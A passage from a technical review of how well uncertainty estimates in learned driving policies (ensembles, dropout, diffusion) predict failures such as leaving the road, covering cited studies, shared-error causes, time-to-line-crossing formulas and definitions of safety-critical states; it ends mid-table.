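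In the least uncertain tenth of drives, 1.01 per cent failed. The rate rose with each tenth and reached 14.96 per cent in the most uncertain one. All three kinds of failure, including leaving the road, became more common as uncertainty increased. Uncertainty estimates therefore seem to have some use for safety. Anyone choosing which drives to review would find failures about 15 times as often in the most uncertain tenth as in the least uncertain, without needing an expert to label anything, and Marvi and colleagues recommend the estimate for this purpose.

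A request rule has to do more than that, because it also matters how many failures lie outside the top group. The published rates set a limit. If r₁ to r₁₀ are the failure rates of the ten groups, the share of all failures that falls in the top group is r₁₀ divided by the sum of all ten, because the groups are equal in size. None of the other nine rates is below 1.01 per cent, so

share caught ≤ 14.96 / (14.96 + 9 × 1.01) = 14.96 / 24.05 ≈ 0.62

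Flagging the most uncertain tenth of drives therefore catches at most 62 per cent of failures and misses at least 38 per cent. The share caught is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that the failure rate stays at 1.01 per cent through nine groups and then jumps. Marvi and colleagues also give average rates for the policy of 2.25 per cent for collisions, 1.13 per cent for leaving the road and 0.20 per cent for unfinished drives, which add up to 3.58 per cent. If these rates hold for the same set of drives, the top group contains at least 42 per cent of the failures. The share could be higher because some drives may have failed in two ways and been counted twice in the total.

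Almost any uncertainty threshold would miss some failures. Of the roughly 11,300 drives in the least uncertain tenth, 1.01 per cent, or about 114, failed. Catching them would mean flagging drives with some of the lowest uncertainty estimates. In the most uncertain tenth, about 85 per cent of drives did not fail, so many requests for help there would have been false alarms.

These figures group whole drives by uncertainty, so they do not show whether uncertainty was high in the seconds before a failure. A drive in the top group might still contain an unsafe action at a moment when the estimate was low, and a drive in a lower group might contain a brief spike in uncertainty just before a failure. The 62 per cent limit therefore applies to a rule that flags whole drives. A rule that uses the estimate moment by moment could do better or worse. The reward did not include keeping to a lane, so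 a vehicle that crossed a lane marking but stayed on the road and hit nothing would not count as a failure.

### The 100 most uncertain moments of a drive

Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, examined single moments of driving. Their policy for the CARLA simulator is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible output over several steps. It produces 128 plans for the next two seconds, each from a different noise sample. All the plans come from one network, despite the name "ensemble diffusion". Wintel and colleagues calculate the speed needed to follow each plan and use the variance of these speeds as the uncertainty estimate.

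They recorded one evaluation on 36 long routes, about 700,000 frames, and inspected the scenes around the 100 highest values. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, and 36 of those involved changing lanes or crossing a junction. They found no clear reason for the high value in the other 17. So most of the high values came when a careful driver would also pay more attention.

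The car collided with something in 7 of the 100 scenes and did something else unsafe in another 9, such as cutting into traffic or stopping for no reason. The other 84 scenes contained neither, but some requests in them might still have been worthwhile, because a risky action can turn out well by luck.

The selection covers only the 100 most uncertain scenes, so it cannot be used to count failures at low uncertainty. Other figures in the study allow a rough estimate. Over repeated evaluations, the policy had 1.10 collisions with vehicles per kilometre. The 36 routes average 1.5 kilometres and the policy completed about 92 per cent of the distance, so one evaluation covers roughly 50 kilometres and would typically include about 55 such collisions. If the recorded evaluation was typical, most of its collisions happened outside the 100 selected scenes. Some of those collisions may not be low-uncertainty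 failures, because a lower uncertainty threshold would flag many more than 100 scenes.

Wintel and colleagues show one clear case. The policy changes lanes during a right turn, ignores a vehicle to its right and hits it, and the uncertainty estimate does not spike beforehand. They suggest that the training data may have contained too few or too one-sided examples of such situations. A simpler explanation may be that the estimate measures only disagreement about speed, while this collision came from a lane change. The 128 plans could have disagreed about direction without affecting the estimate. The estimate could also miss such disagreement when a car drifts over a lane marking at a steady speed.

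Wintel and colleagues still got some practical value from this limited signal by adding a rule that brakes whenever the variance exceeds 0.4. In towns that the policy had not trained on, collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. Driving more slowly throughout could also raise the overall driving score, but it caused more time-outs, which suggests that the rule's braking was better timed. On the 36 long routes, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more time-outs cancelled the benefit in the overall score. These differences are uncertain because the scores varied widely between runs.

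### Steering studies from 2018 to 2024

Older studies of networks that steer from camera images are more relevant to the road edge, because many of the failures they counted were departures from the road. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, used dropout to estimate the uncertainty of two such networks in a simulator. One network predicted the steering angle as a continuous number, and the other chose among 200 narrow ranges of angle. The researchers labelled 200 images by hand. For each image, they drew a straight line from the car in the direction of the predicted angle, representing about three seconds of travel, and labelled the image unsafe if the line left the road.

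For the network with the continuous output, variance was not much better than guessing at telling unsafe images from safe ones. The chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen safe one was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for a score that carries no information. This raises doubts about the request rules described earlier, most of which use the variance of continuous steering outputs, though they mostly compute it from ensembles rather than dropout.

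The network that chose among ranges allowed other uncertainty scores, and mutual information did best, at 0.77. At Michelmore and colleagues' threshold, it flagged 81 per cent of unsafe images and 28 per cent of safe ones. The other 19 per cent of unsafe images nearly fit the table's definition of low-uncertainty failures, and the danger in each was leaving the road. However, a straight line is a crude forecast, because a real policy would steer again many times in three seconds. The false alarms would also be a burden, because the simulator sent about six images a second and safe driving would therefore produce between one and two flagged images every second.

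Michelmore and colleagues then let the car drive at about 15 miles per hour until it crashed. Three seconds before a crash, mutual information detected 73 per cent of crashes, with a false-alarm rate of 28 per cent. They set each threshold using the same data on which they measured its hit rate, so performance on new drives could be worse.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019) tried to predict infractions in CARLA, including driving onto the kerb and entering the opposite lane. Their score combined several measures of the spread of dropout outputs with the change in those outputs from one moment to the next, and they report that it predicts infractions reliably. The median score was 0.788 in the town where the policy had trained and 0.820 in a new town, which suggests that the general level of uncertainty rises only slightly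 in unfamiliar places. The score could still spike just before infractions, which is what a rule for requesting help needs.

In the junction experiment by Shao and colleagues, the chance that a wrong prediction scored higher than a correct one was between 0.86 and 0.92 at the familiar junction, depending on the score. At the junction in the United States, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.79, and the predictions also became less accurate. At the Bulgarian junction, it hardly fell. These networks predicted what other road users would do and did not steer, so the figures cannot be carried over to lane keeping. They do show that a score can become less able to pick out errors in a place where errors are more frequent.

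*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports the strongest results on cars leaving the road. The study used 265 failures in which a simulated car left the track. Some happened because of rain, snow, fog or darkness, which were absent from the driving network's training data. Others happened in sunshine with networks that researchers had deliberately made faulty. Grewal and colleagues recorded uncertainty during normal sunny driving and set a threshold that such driving should very rarely exceed. They then checked whether the uncertainty estimate crossed this threshold one, two or three seconds before the car left the track.

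On this test, ensembles of 5, 10 or 50 networks caught between 94 and 96 per cent of failures on average over the three warning times, and between 84 and 88 per cent at three seconds. On average, between 78 and 96 per cent of their warnings were correct. Dropout caught 88 to 92 per cent of failures, but only about 37 per cent of its warnings were correct. Five networks needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, so computing time is no obstacle to using a small ensemble. At 30 miles per hour, a three-second warning gives the car about 40 metres of road, which would be ample for many corrections.

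The ensembles found failures in mild rain, fog and snow the hardest to catch. At three seconds, they caught 70 to 79 per cent of these and all of the failures in extreme conditions. One would expect this if ensemble variance mainly detects images unlike the training data. A drift towards the edge on a clear day, in a lane like those in the training data, changes the image much less than a snowstorm at night does.

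The deliberately faulty networks failed in ordinary sunshine, and the ensembles caught 81 to 87 per cent of their failures at three seconds. This may not answer the objection, because the networks whose disagreement Grewal and colleagues measured appear not to be the networks that drove. The drives came from an existing collection, and the researchers trained new networks to compute the uncertainty, keeping only those that could complete several laps without a failure. So a faulty network took the car to an unusual position, and a set of competent networks disagreed about the resulting images. This is a useful design for a monitor, and may well be better than measuring a policy's own uncertainty. But it does not show whether the faulty network, or an ensemble of networks with the same fault, would have been uncertain.

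### Uncertainty and distance to the boundary

None of these studies reports how uncertainty varies with the distance to a lane or road boundary. Marvi and colleagues count vehicles that left the road, and Grewal and colleagues look at the seconds before a car left the track, but neither study relates uncertainty to that distance. Wintel and colleagues mapped their uncertainty estimate along whole routes and found it was higher near junctions and bends than on straight stretches, but their maps don't show where the car was within the lane.

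Without that measurement, the evidence fits two different patterns. Variance may rise steadily as the car nears the edge, as the argument from drift predicts, and most missed departures may result from a badly chosen threshold. Or variance may stay low near the edge in ordinary conditions, and the good average results may come from cases with bad weather, traffic or other conspicuous changes. MetaDrive provides most of what researchers need to distinguish the two, because the policy's inputs include the distance to the boundaries and a trained expert can give its action in every state. Researchers could group the states by distance to the boundary and count how many unsafe actions in each group have a variance below the threshold.

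## Why several models can agree on the wrong action

The argument for having a policy request help when it is uncertain assumes that its mistakes happen mainly in unfamiliar states and that its uncertainty estimate rises in those states. The estimate may not rise if all the networks extrapolate in the same way. Conflicting demonstrations, missing inputs or misleading cues can also cause mistakes in states that are common in the training data.

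*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out how disagreement depends on shared error. Its subject is groups of models that score the output of another AI system, but the algebra also fits steering networks. Suppose each of J networks makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. The expected ensemble variance is then

V = σ² × (J − 1)/J × (1 − ρ)

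For five networks with a typical steering error of 0.2, σ² is 0.04, which gives these values:

| Correlation between errors | Expected ensemble variance | Expected squared error of the average action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0320 | 0.0080 |
| 0.9 | 0.0032 | 0.0368 |
| 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.0397 |

As the correlation rises, the average action gets worse while the networks agree more. At 0.99, the expected variance is below the threshold of 0.001 that Cai and colleagues used in MetaDrive. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes that the models' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Detecting one requires further assumptions or an outside reference. For a car, that reference could be the expert's action.

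### Shared data and architecture

The networks in an ensemble usually have the same structure and learn from the same recordings. Suppose the recordings cover positions up to half a metre from the lane centre, where a gentle correction is enough. All the networks may continue this gentle trend at 1.5 metres out, where the expert would turn the wheel sharply. The recordings contain no examples that far out, so training does not penalise this error.

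*Position* compares an ensemble of ten networks with a reference of 200 networks, ten trained on each of 20 separate datasets from the same source. The ensemble's variance was lower than the reference's, because networks that share a dataset cannot show how much the prediction would change with a different one. Bootstrapping, in which each network trains on its own random sample of the recordings, still underestimated the variance in the same experiments. If the recordings contain no driving near the road edge, the random samples won't contain any either.

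Sharing an architecture also makes models more likely to err together. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 across families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Steering is a different task, but five copies of one architecture trained on the same data would probably have even more errors in common.

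The members of an ensemble do not always extrapolate alike. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, treats this as something to check in each application, and several checks have favoured ensembles. The pendulum networks of Menda and colleagues disagreed more away from their training data. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), disagreement between three networks rose on corrupted brain scans when a single network's confidence did not reflect the problem. *RADMI* (2026) compared six uncertainty scores on a task in which a network labels every pixel of an image. Ensemble uncertainty correlated most strongly with the actual errors, at 0.715, compared with 0.467 for dropout.

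*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) provides the closest evidence from driving. The experiments used CarRacing, a simple simulator that shows a car and its track from above. A policy was trained using the disagreement among five cloned networks. It earned a reward when their disagreement was below the level that only 2 per cent of the expert's own data exceeded, and a penalty when it was above that level. With a single demonstration drive, the best policy trained this way scored 61 or 112 per cent higher than the best cloned policy, depending on which expert supplied the drive. Disagreement was therefore a useful training signal for where to drive.

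For one type of learner, though, disagreement often stayed below the threshold and the reward hardly varied. This may be harmless if the learner stayed close to the demonstrated driving, but it could also mean that the five networks agreed in states where there was no good basis for agreement.

The score can also leave out disagreement about steering, because Petrazzini and Antonelo weight the networks' disagreement by the learner's action. If the learner drives straight towards the edge of the track, its steering command is zero, and the score includes only disagreement about throttle and brake, even if the five networks differ widely on how far to turn.

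### Averaging two good actions

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. In half the demonstrations the expert steers −0.4 to pass it on one side, and in the other half +0.4 to pass it on the other. The observation is the same each time. A network that returns one steering number a, and trains on squared error, minimises

½(a + 0.4)² + ½(a − 0.4)² = a² + 0.16

This is lowest at a = 0, so every network in the ensemble steers straight at the obstacle, and a larger network would do the same.

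More data makes the networks agree more closely. If each network trains on its own random sample of n such demonstrations and returns the sample's average, the variance between networks is about 0.16/n. Suppose the car requests help when this variance exceeds 0.001. With 100 demonstrations the variance is 0.0016, so the car requests help. With 1,000 it is 0.00016, so the car does not, although it is still heading for the obstacle.

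The algebra holds for any policy of this kind, but how often it matters on real roads depends on how often experts split so evenly. A rule that also estimates the variance of the expert's actions would get 0.16 here and ask for help. Another remedy is to use a policy that can represent two separate actions, such as a diffusion policy, so that it can choose one side or the other. But its sampled actions would also have a variance of about 0.16, so a rule that uses this variance would ask for help even though both choices are safe.

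### Missing information and blind spots

In the obstacle example, either of the expert's actions would have been safe. The problem is harder when only one action is safe and the policy's inputs do not show which. Suppose snow covers a straight road, and the camera image looks the same whether the car is too far left or too far right. The expert can see marker posts outside the camera's view and steers back towards the centre, with a steering value of +0.3 in one case and −0.3 in the other. If both cases are equally common, the networks will learn to output 0 in both, and more recordings will only make them agree more closely. A diffusion policy would not solve this, because it would pick a direction at random and be wrong half the time.

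Estimating how much the expert's actions vary helps if both cases are common, but it helps less when the dangerous case is rare. Suppose the ground beside the lane is usually firm and the expert drives straight on, but occasionally it is a soft verge that the policy cannot distinguish from firm ground, and the expert steers −0.3 to get away from it. If the verge is soft in one recording out of ten, the variance of the expert's actions is 0.0081. If it is soft in one out of 100, the variance is 0.0009, and the networks' average output is −0.003. The warning weakens as the soft verge becomes rarer, although driving onto it is just as harmful.

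*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in policies that learn by trial and error in a simulator. In its driving example, the simulator contains no ambulances, and the policy has no input that distinguishes an ambulance from other vehicles. On a real road, the policy would confidently drive on when it should pull over for an ambulance. The paper defines a blind spot as a state, as the policy observes it, that corresponds to at least one real situation in which the policy's action is unacceptable.

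Under this definition, a single unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot. Acceptable actions, however many, cannot prove that the state is safe, because the next real situation that looks the same may need a different action. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that further training in the simulator cannot help while the policy's inputs stay the same. They also find that methods for detecting unusual inputs are not directly applicable, because blind spots need not be rare. An estimate of scatter would not help with the ambulance either, because the simulator never produced two conflicting answers.

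One proposed solution is to train a separate classifier to predict which states are blind spots, using feedback from someone who can observe more than the policy can. This works only if blind spots are linked to something the policy does observe. For example, an ambulance might be recognisable by its size or colour.

The tests used two simple games, with a program giving the feedback. In one, a bird must fly low near copper pipes, but its inputs do not distinguish copper from steel. When the program flagged only more serious mistakes, the average reward was −316 if the bird never asked for help and about 13 if it always asked. With a classifier trained on corrections to its own flying, the bird asked for help 14 per cent of the time and averaged −125. Another classifier learned from an expert's flights, after a check of which differences from the bird's own choices were acceptable, and the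 average was −373, worse than never asking. The expert had flown low from the start, so the feedback did not cover the dangerous states that the bird reached by flying high. Demonstrations of careful driving in the middle of a lane could have the same gap.

### Wrong cues

A policy may have the information it needs but learn to use something else. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can fit the recordings well by braking when the light is on, but on the road it will then fail to brake for a pedestrian, because nothing has switched the light on. This mistake is called causal confusion because the network treats an effect of braking as its cause.

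According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), the most common form is copying the previous action. Steering usually changes little from one moment to the next, so repeating the last command gives a small error on most of a recording. When a straight road starts to bend, a policy that copies will tend to keep the wheel straight. If every network in the ensemble has learned to copy, they will all return almost the same command because they all receive the same previous one.

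Testing on recorded data can hide the problem. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results for two policies that drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, only one of which received the car's recent positions. The policy with this history predicted held-out demonstrations better but did worse on all three driving measures. It needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30 for the other, had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, and covered only about half the distance. The numbers of collisions varied widely, however.

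The problem persists in recent driving systems. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a system can get competitive driving scores from navigation instructions and its own motion, without any view of the road. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes this shortcut to designs that mix the car's motion with information about the scene, and its own design separates the two.

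Removing an input may not remove the shortcut. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that when a drone policy's last command was withheld, the policy relied on measured velocity instead. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes how a network can infer the car's past motion from how background features shift between frames. In MetaDrive, the policy's inputs include the vehicle's current steering, so a policy could learn the same shortcut there.

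Causal confusion explains why one network makes the mistake. An ensemble fails to reveal it only if the other networks rely on the same cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows separately trained networks doing this on artificial data. Each example had one simple feature that predicted the correct label only 75 per cent of the time and several complicated features that always did. The networks all relied on the simple feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75 per cent accuracy.

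When all the features were equally simple, the networks relied on different ones, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15 and 20 per cent respectively. Driving policies in an ensemble may therefore share a wrong cue if it is much easier to use than the rest. The previous steering command is a likely example, because a network only has to copy it.

More expressive policies can also learn the wrong cues. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot with a diffusion policy had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement occurred more often with a particular background colour. Against the colour associated with horizontal pulling, the robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall. It succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, and in 84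 per cent after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations.

Disagreement can reveal a wrong cue if the designer makes the policies use different inputs. De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contained a policy for each subset. They then asked the expert about the states in which these policies disagreed most. In the dashboard example, a policy that uses the light and a policy that uses the view of the road would disagree as soon as a pedestrian appeared. Their method needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger to find the right inputs.

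In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proposed training each new ensemble member on features that earlier members did not use. This made their classifiers more robust to noise, but they did not test whether disagreement between the members could warn a driver. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) instead takes a finished driving system and compares the cues it relies on with a rule from physics and geometry, so that the check does not inherit the patterns in the training data.

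### Familiar states that the policy has not learned

Cai and colleagues argue that variance-based rules rarely trigger a request for help in frequently visited states, even where the policy's action still differs from the expert's. This is possible, but the number of visits alone doesn't explain it. The networks change when they train on what the expert did in a state, not when the car drives through it. If the expert was consistent, the networks should learn the right action as their disagreement shrinks, so if the error remains, something else must be preventing them from learning it.

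Like averaging, missing information and wrong cues, regularisation could lead several models to agree on the wrong action. Regularisation methods discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large weights. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 training examples come from near the road edge, and the networks steer 0.4 too little in all of them. This adds only 0.00032 to the average squared error. If steering correctly near the edge requires a sharp change in the network's output, learning that change could increase the weight penalty by more than it reduces the error. All the networks would then learn the same smooth response and turn too gently.

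This is why the biased ensemble in *Position* underestimated its epistemic uncertainty. The true curve in that experiment oscillates about seven and a half times over the first 40 per cent of its range and is simple after that. Regularisation kept the networks from learning the oscillating part. *Position* finds the same pattern on a real dataset, though neither experiment involves driving.

The evidence from Cai and colleagues is less direct. Comparing different stages of training, they report that the uncertainty rule keeps calling the expert at the same locations even after the policy has become competent there. This is the opposite of the fault they describe in familiar states, though both may occur in different parts of a map. Together, the two faults suggest that the policy's experience of a state does not reliably predict how much the networks will disagree there.

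### Certainty in a model that cannot be right

A Bayesian model can also become confident in a wrong explanation. It assigns probabilities to a range of possible explanations and updates them as data arrives, which works well if one of the explanations is right. If none is, the model is misspecified. The probabilities still have to add up to one, and they usually concentrate on whichever explanation fits the data least badly.

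In an invented example, a model assumes that steering is always proportional to the car's distance d from the lane centre, so a = kd, plus noise with a known variance s². If the model starts with no preference about k, its uncertainty after seeing the data is

Var(k) = s² / Σ dᵢ²

The expert's actions do not appear in this formula. They affect the estimate of k, but not how certain the model is about it. Each new observation away from the centre makes the model more certain, even if the model fits that observation badly.

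Suppose that in 99 of every 100 recorded moments the car is 0.5 metres from the centre and the expert does not steer. In the other, the car is 1.5 metres out and the expert steers −0.6. The best value of k is about −0.033, so at 1.5 metres the model steers only −0.05, which would barely turn the car. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation of that prediction falls from 0.029 after 100 moments to 0.003 after 10,000, although the prediction is still wrong.

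A neural network could represent the sharp turn that this straight-line model cannot. *Position* accepts that sufficiently flexible networks should not have this kind of limitation, and considers the bias from limited data and regularisation more important. But a flexible network can still lack a relevant input or be trained with a wrong assumption about the pattern of noise.

*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) reports the second problem in models tested on recordings of drivers on German motorways. The models predict where a car might go and how likely it is to leave the predicted area. Every test case closely resembled cases in the training data, and the models were even given the lane that the driver was heading for. A model based on the normal distribution was reasonably accurate when the predicted chance of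 leaving the area was 1% or more. For smaller chances it was highly inaccurate, and combining up to four normal distributions did not help.

Drivers mostly stayed in their lanes but occasionally swerved, a pattern these distributions describe poorly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger datasets would not make such models accurate enough for safety guarantees. Their models predicted other drivers' movements and did not steer, but the study shows confident errors in familiar situations on real roads.

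### Which causes are likely at the road edge

None of these experiments measured variance near the road edge either. The likely causes of shared errors there depend on how the developers trained the policy and what it can observe. If a policy has only copied careful driving, the edge is unfamiliar, and the main concern is that the networks extrapolate in similar ways. DAgger and HG-DAgger add examples of recovery from the edge, which should reduce this problem. Wrong cues, regularisation and missing information can still lead the networks to agree on a wrong action.

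Averaging probably doesn't explain errors at an ordinary road edge, because only one direction leads back to the lane and the expert's corrections should agree. It is a more plausible explanation at a motorway exit. If half the drivers leave and half continue, and the policy isn't told which route to take, it may steer between the two, towards the barrier.

Missing information is a plausible cause for a policy that uses a camera, since snow or worn markings can hide the edge, but it is less plausible in MetaDrive, where the inputs include the distances to both boundaries. Copying the previous command seems a more likely cause of a slow drift out of the lane. The correct command changes only slightly from one moment to the next, so a policy that copies looks nearly right until its small errors have carried the car to the edge. De Haan and colleagues provide evidence that policies copy, and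 the artificial data shows that different networks can rely on the same simple cue. The claim that copying and a shared cue together keep variance low at a road edge is an inference from these results.

### What better uncertainty estimators can fix

One reply is that these are faults of current estimators and researchers can build better ones. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) takes this view and calls for richer ways to represent what a model does not know. Three existing alternatives to ensemble variance show what such improvements can achieve.

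Random network distillation measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to reproduce these numbers on the training data. The novelty score of a new observation is the difference between the two networks' outputs. Because the score does not depend on steering, it can rise even when all the policies extrapolate in the same way. But the second network also extrapolates, and if it happens to do so accurately, the score stays low.

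Distance-aware networks address a related weakness: an ordinary network may give two different observations almost the same internal representation, so that later layers process a car at the road edge almost as if it were in the middle. A distance-aware network limits this during training, then bases its uncertainty on how far a new observation is from the training examples. It still cannot distinguish two situations that produce identical observations. *Position* adds that distance-based scores do not account for systematic bias.

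Diffusion-based scores use a policy that has learned to remove noise from the expert's actions. To test a new state, the method adds noise to the policy's proposed action and measures how well the policy removes it. A large error suggests that the state or the action is unfamiliar. The policy can also represent two good ways round an obstacle, so it doesn't have to average them into a wrong action.

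| Cause of the shared error | Random network distillation and distance-aware networks | Diffusion policy and its score |
|---|---|---|
| Networks extrapolate alike | Can warn if the score rises away from the data | Can warn if the score rises away from the data |
| Averaging two good actions | No warning in a familiar state | Policy can choose one of the two |
| Missing information | No warning if the observation is familiar | Policy may choose the wrong action without a warning |
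| Wrong cue | Can warn only if the state is also unfamiliar | Can warn only if the state or action is also unfamiliar |
| Familiar state not learned | No warning | No reliable warning |

Better estimators therefore help most when the policy has never trained near the road edge. For errors in familiar states, *Position* points to models that learn to predict the policy's error, since bias in the policy does not distort their predictions in the same way. The blind-spot classifier of Ramakrishnan and colleagues is similar. Both approaches need examples of the policy's mistakes, so someone has to find out what the policy does near the edge and judge whether it was acceptable.

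## Why a small steering error matters more near the road edge

Engineers can measure the room a car has left as a distance or as a time, and ensemble variance measures neither. The safety margin is the distance between the car's side and the lane or road boundary. The time to line crossing is how long the car will take to cross that boundary if it keeps its current course.

### Margin and time on a straight road

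Mammar, Glaser and Netto (2006), in *Time to Line Crossing for Lane Departure Avoidance*, derive formulas for several shapes of road and path. The simplest is for a straight road and a car that holds its heading. If the car travels at speed v and points away from the lane's direction by an angle ψ, it moves sideways at v sin ψ, so

time to line crossing = margin / (v sin ψ)

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), a heading error of 1 degree moves the car sideways at about 0.44 metres per second, so it crosses the line in about 1.9 seconds. If the car starts 0.2 metres from the line, the same error takes it across in under half a second.

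| Heading error at 25 m/s | Time with 0.85 m left | Time with 0.20 m left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | 3.9 s | 0.92 s |
| 1 degree | 1.9 s | 0.46 s |
| 2 degrees | 0.97 s | 0.23 s |

The result also depends on which part of the car the designer measures from. Standardland's *TTLC*, a glossary entry on vehicle warning systems, leaves that choice open. Mammar and colleagues measure from the front tyre, which is further from the line than the bodywork. They get 2.4 seconds for a centred car with the same speed and heading error.

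Drivers seem to pay attention to time as well as distance. In *The limits of path error-neglecting in straight lane driving*, drivers had to ignore errors until the last moment they could still correct them comfortably. The faster they approached the line sideways, the further from it they began to correct, so the time left before crossing it was roughly constant over a wide range of speeds. A person supervising a policy may likewise tolerate an error in the middle of the lane that they would correct at once near the edge.

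A car 1 degree off course can have almost two seconds before it crosses the road edge, or less than half a second if it starts closer to the edge. The networks' outputs and their variance can be the same in both positions. Even if the networks receive the car's distance to the edge, speed and heading as inputs, they will disagree more near the edge only if training happens to produce that pattern.

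Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that in driving systems built from several modules, an uncertainty measure has meaning only in relation to how the rest of the system uses it. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a system that predicts a nearby car will stay in its lane, but the car turns. The prediction is wrong whichever way the car turns, but it affects safety only if the car turns into the system's path.

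### Bends and boundaries

A steering error does not change the car's heading all at once. It makes the car turn, so the heading error and the sideways speed build up. If the car starts parallel to the line and accelerates towards it at a steady rate γ, then

time to line crossing ≈ √(2 × margin / γ)

Mammar and colleagues derive this formula for a car that drives straight on where the road bends, so γ is v²/R, where R is the radius of the bend. At 25 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, γ is 1.25 metres per second squared. The car crosses the line in about 1.2 seconds if it starts in the middle of the lane, and in 0.57 seconds if it starts 0.2 metres from the line.

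A policy that copies its previous command keeps steering straight when it reaches a bend after a straight road. Its heading error is still zero at the start of the bend, so the straight-road formula gives an infinite time to line crossing.

Estimates for the same moment can therefore differ widely. On one bend, Mammar and colleagues calculated 1.5 seconds using the real shape of the road and the car's curved path. They got 0.76 seconds when they treated the path as straight, 1.32 when they treated the road as straight, and 1.86 when they treated both as straight.

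*A comparison of different ways to approximate time-to-line crossing (TLC)* tested, with human drivers, a simple estimate that divides the distance to the line by the car's sideways speed. The estimate was poor in normal driving, when people kept correcting their course. It was more accurate when the car was about to cross the line, in a lane change or because the driver was impaired, but only for a very short time beforehand. According to the paper, an alarm based on this method may leave the driver too little time to respond.

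The time to line crossing also does not reflect what lies beyond the line. If a painted line has a 2.5-metre hard shoulder beside it, a car moving sideways at 0.44 metres per second takes almost six more seconds to cross the shoulder. If there is a kerb in place of the line, the tyre hits it straight away. If the ground drops away there, a correction after the crossing may be useless. A rule meant to prevent harm should therefore also account for the kind of boundary the car is approaching.

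### What makes a state safety-critical

Researchers define a safety-critical state in several ways. Cai and colleagues call a state critical when the expert's action is large, with a norm above 0.5. In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, Prakash, Behl and colleagues compare several other definitions as ways of choosing training data. One keeps only data from junctions, because most collisions happen there, and discards everything recorded during lane following, so a drift towards the edge of a straight road could never count as critical. Another selects states with high dropout variance. A rule for requesting help that used the same score and threshold would miss failures with low uncertainty. Others select states where the policy's action, or its braking alone, differs greatly from the expert's.

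A different approach is to consider how bad a wrong action would be. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the expected total reward after taking it. In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2018) call a state more critical the more the choice of action affects this total. They compare the idea to a driving instructor who tells a student to watch out for an obstacle without saying whether to brake or turn.

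The result depends on how researchers calculate the loss. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes two formulas from earlier work. One subtracts the value of the worst action from the value of the best, and the other subtracts the average value of all the actions from the value of the best. Spielberg and Azaria suggest using the variance of the action values.

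In an invented example, a policy has five possible actions, each worth 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves. On an empty, straight road, every action except a violent swerve keeps the car on the road, but near the edge only one action does.

| State | Values of the five actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, straight road | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
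| Near the edge | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Only the difference between the best and the average shows that the edge is more dangerous. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) measures how much choosing an action reduces the variance of the outcome, and this reduction is also 0.16 in both states here. It then labels a fixed share of states as critical, 10 per cent in its experiments. Like ThriftyDAgger's budget for requests, this share does not depend on how many states are dangerous.

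Three ordinary situations show where the main definitions disagree. Here a small margin means less than 0.3 metres, and the loss of value is the best value minus the average value among the steering commands the policy might plausibly give.

| Situation | Large expert action | Small margin | Large loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift, 0.2 m from a kerb | No | Yes | Yes |
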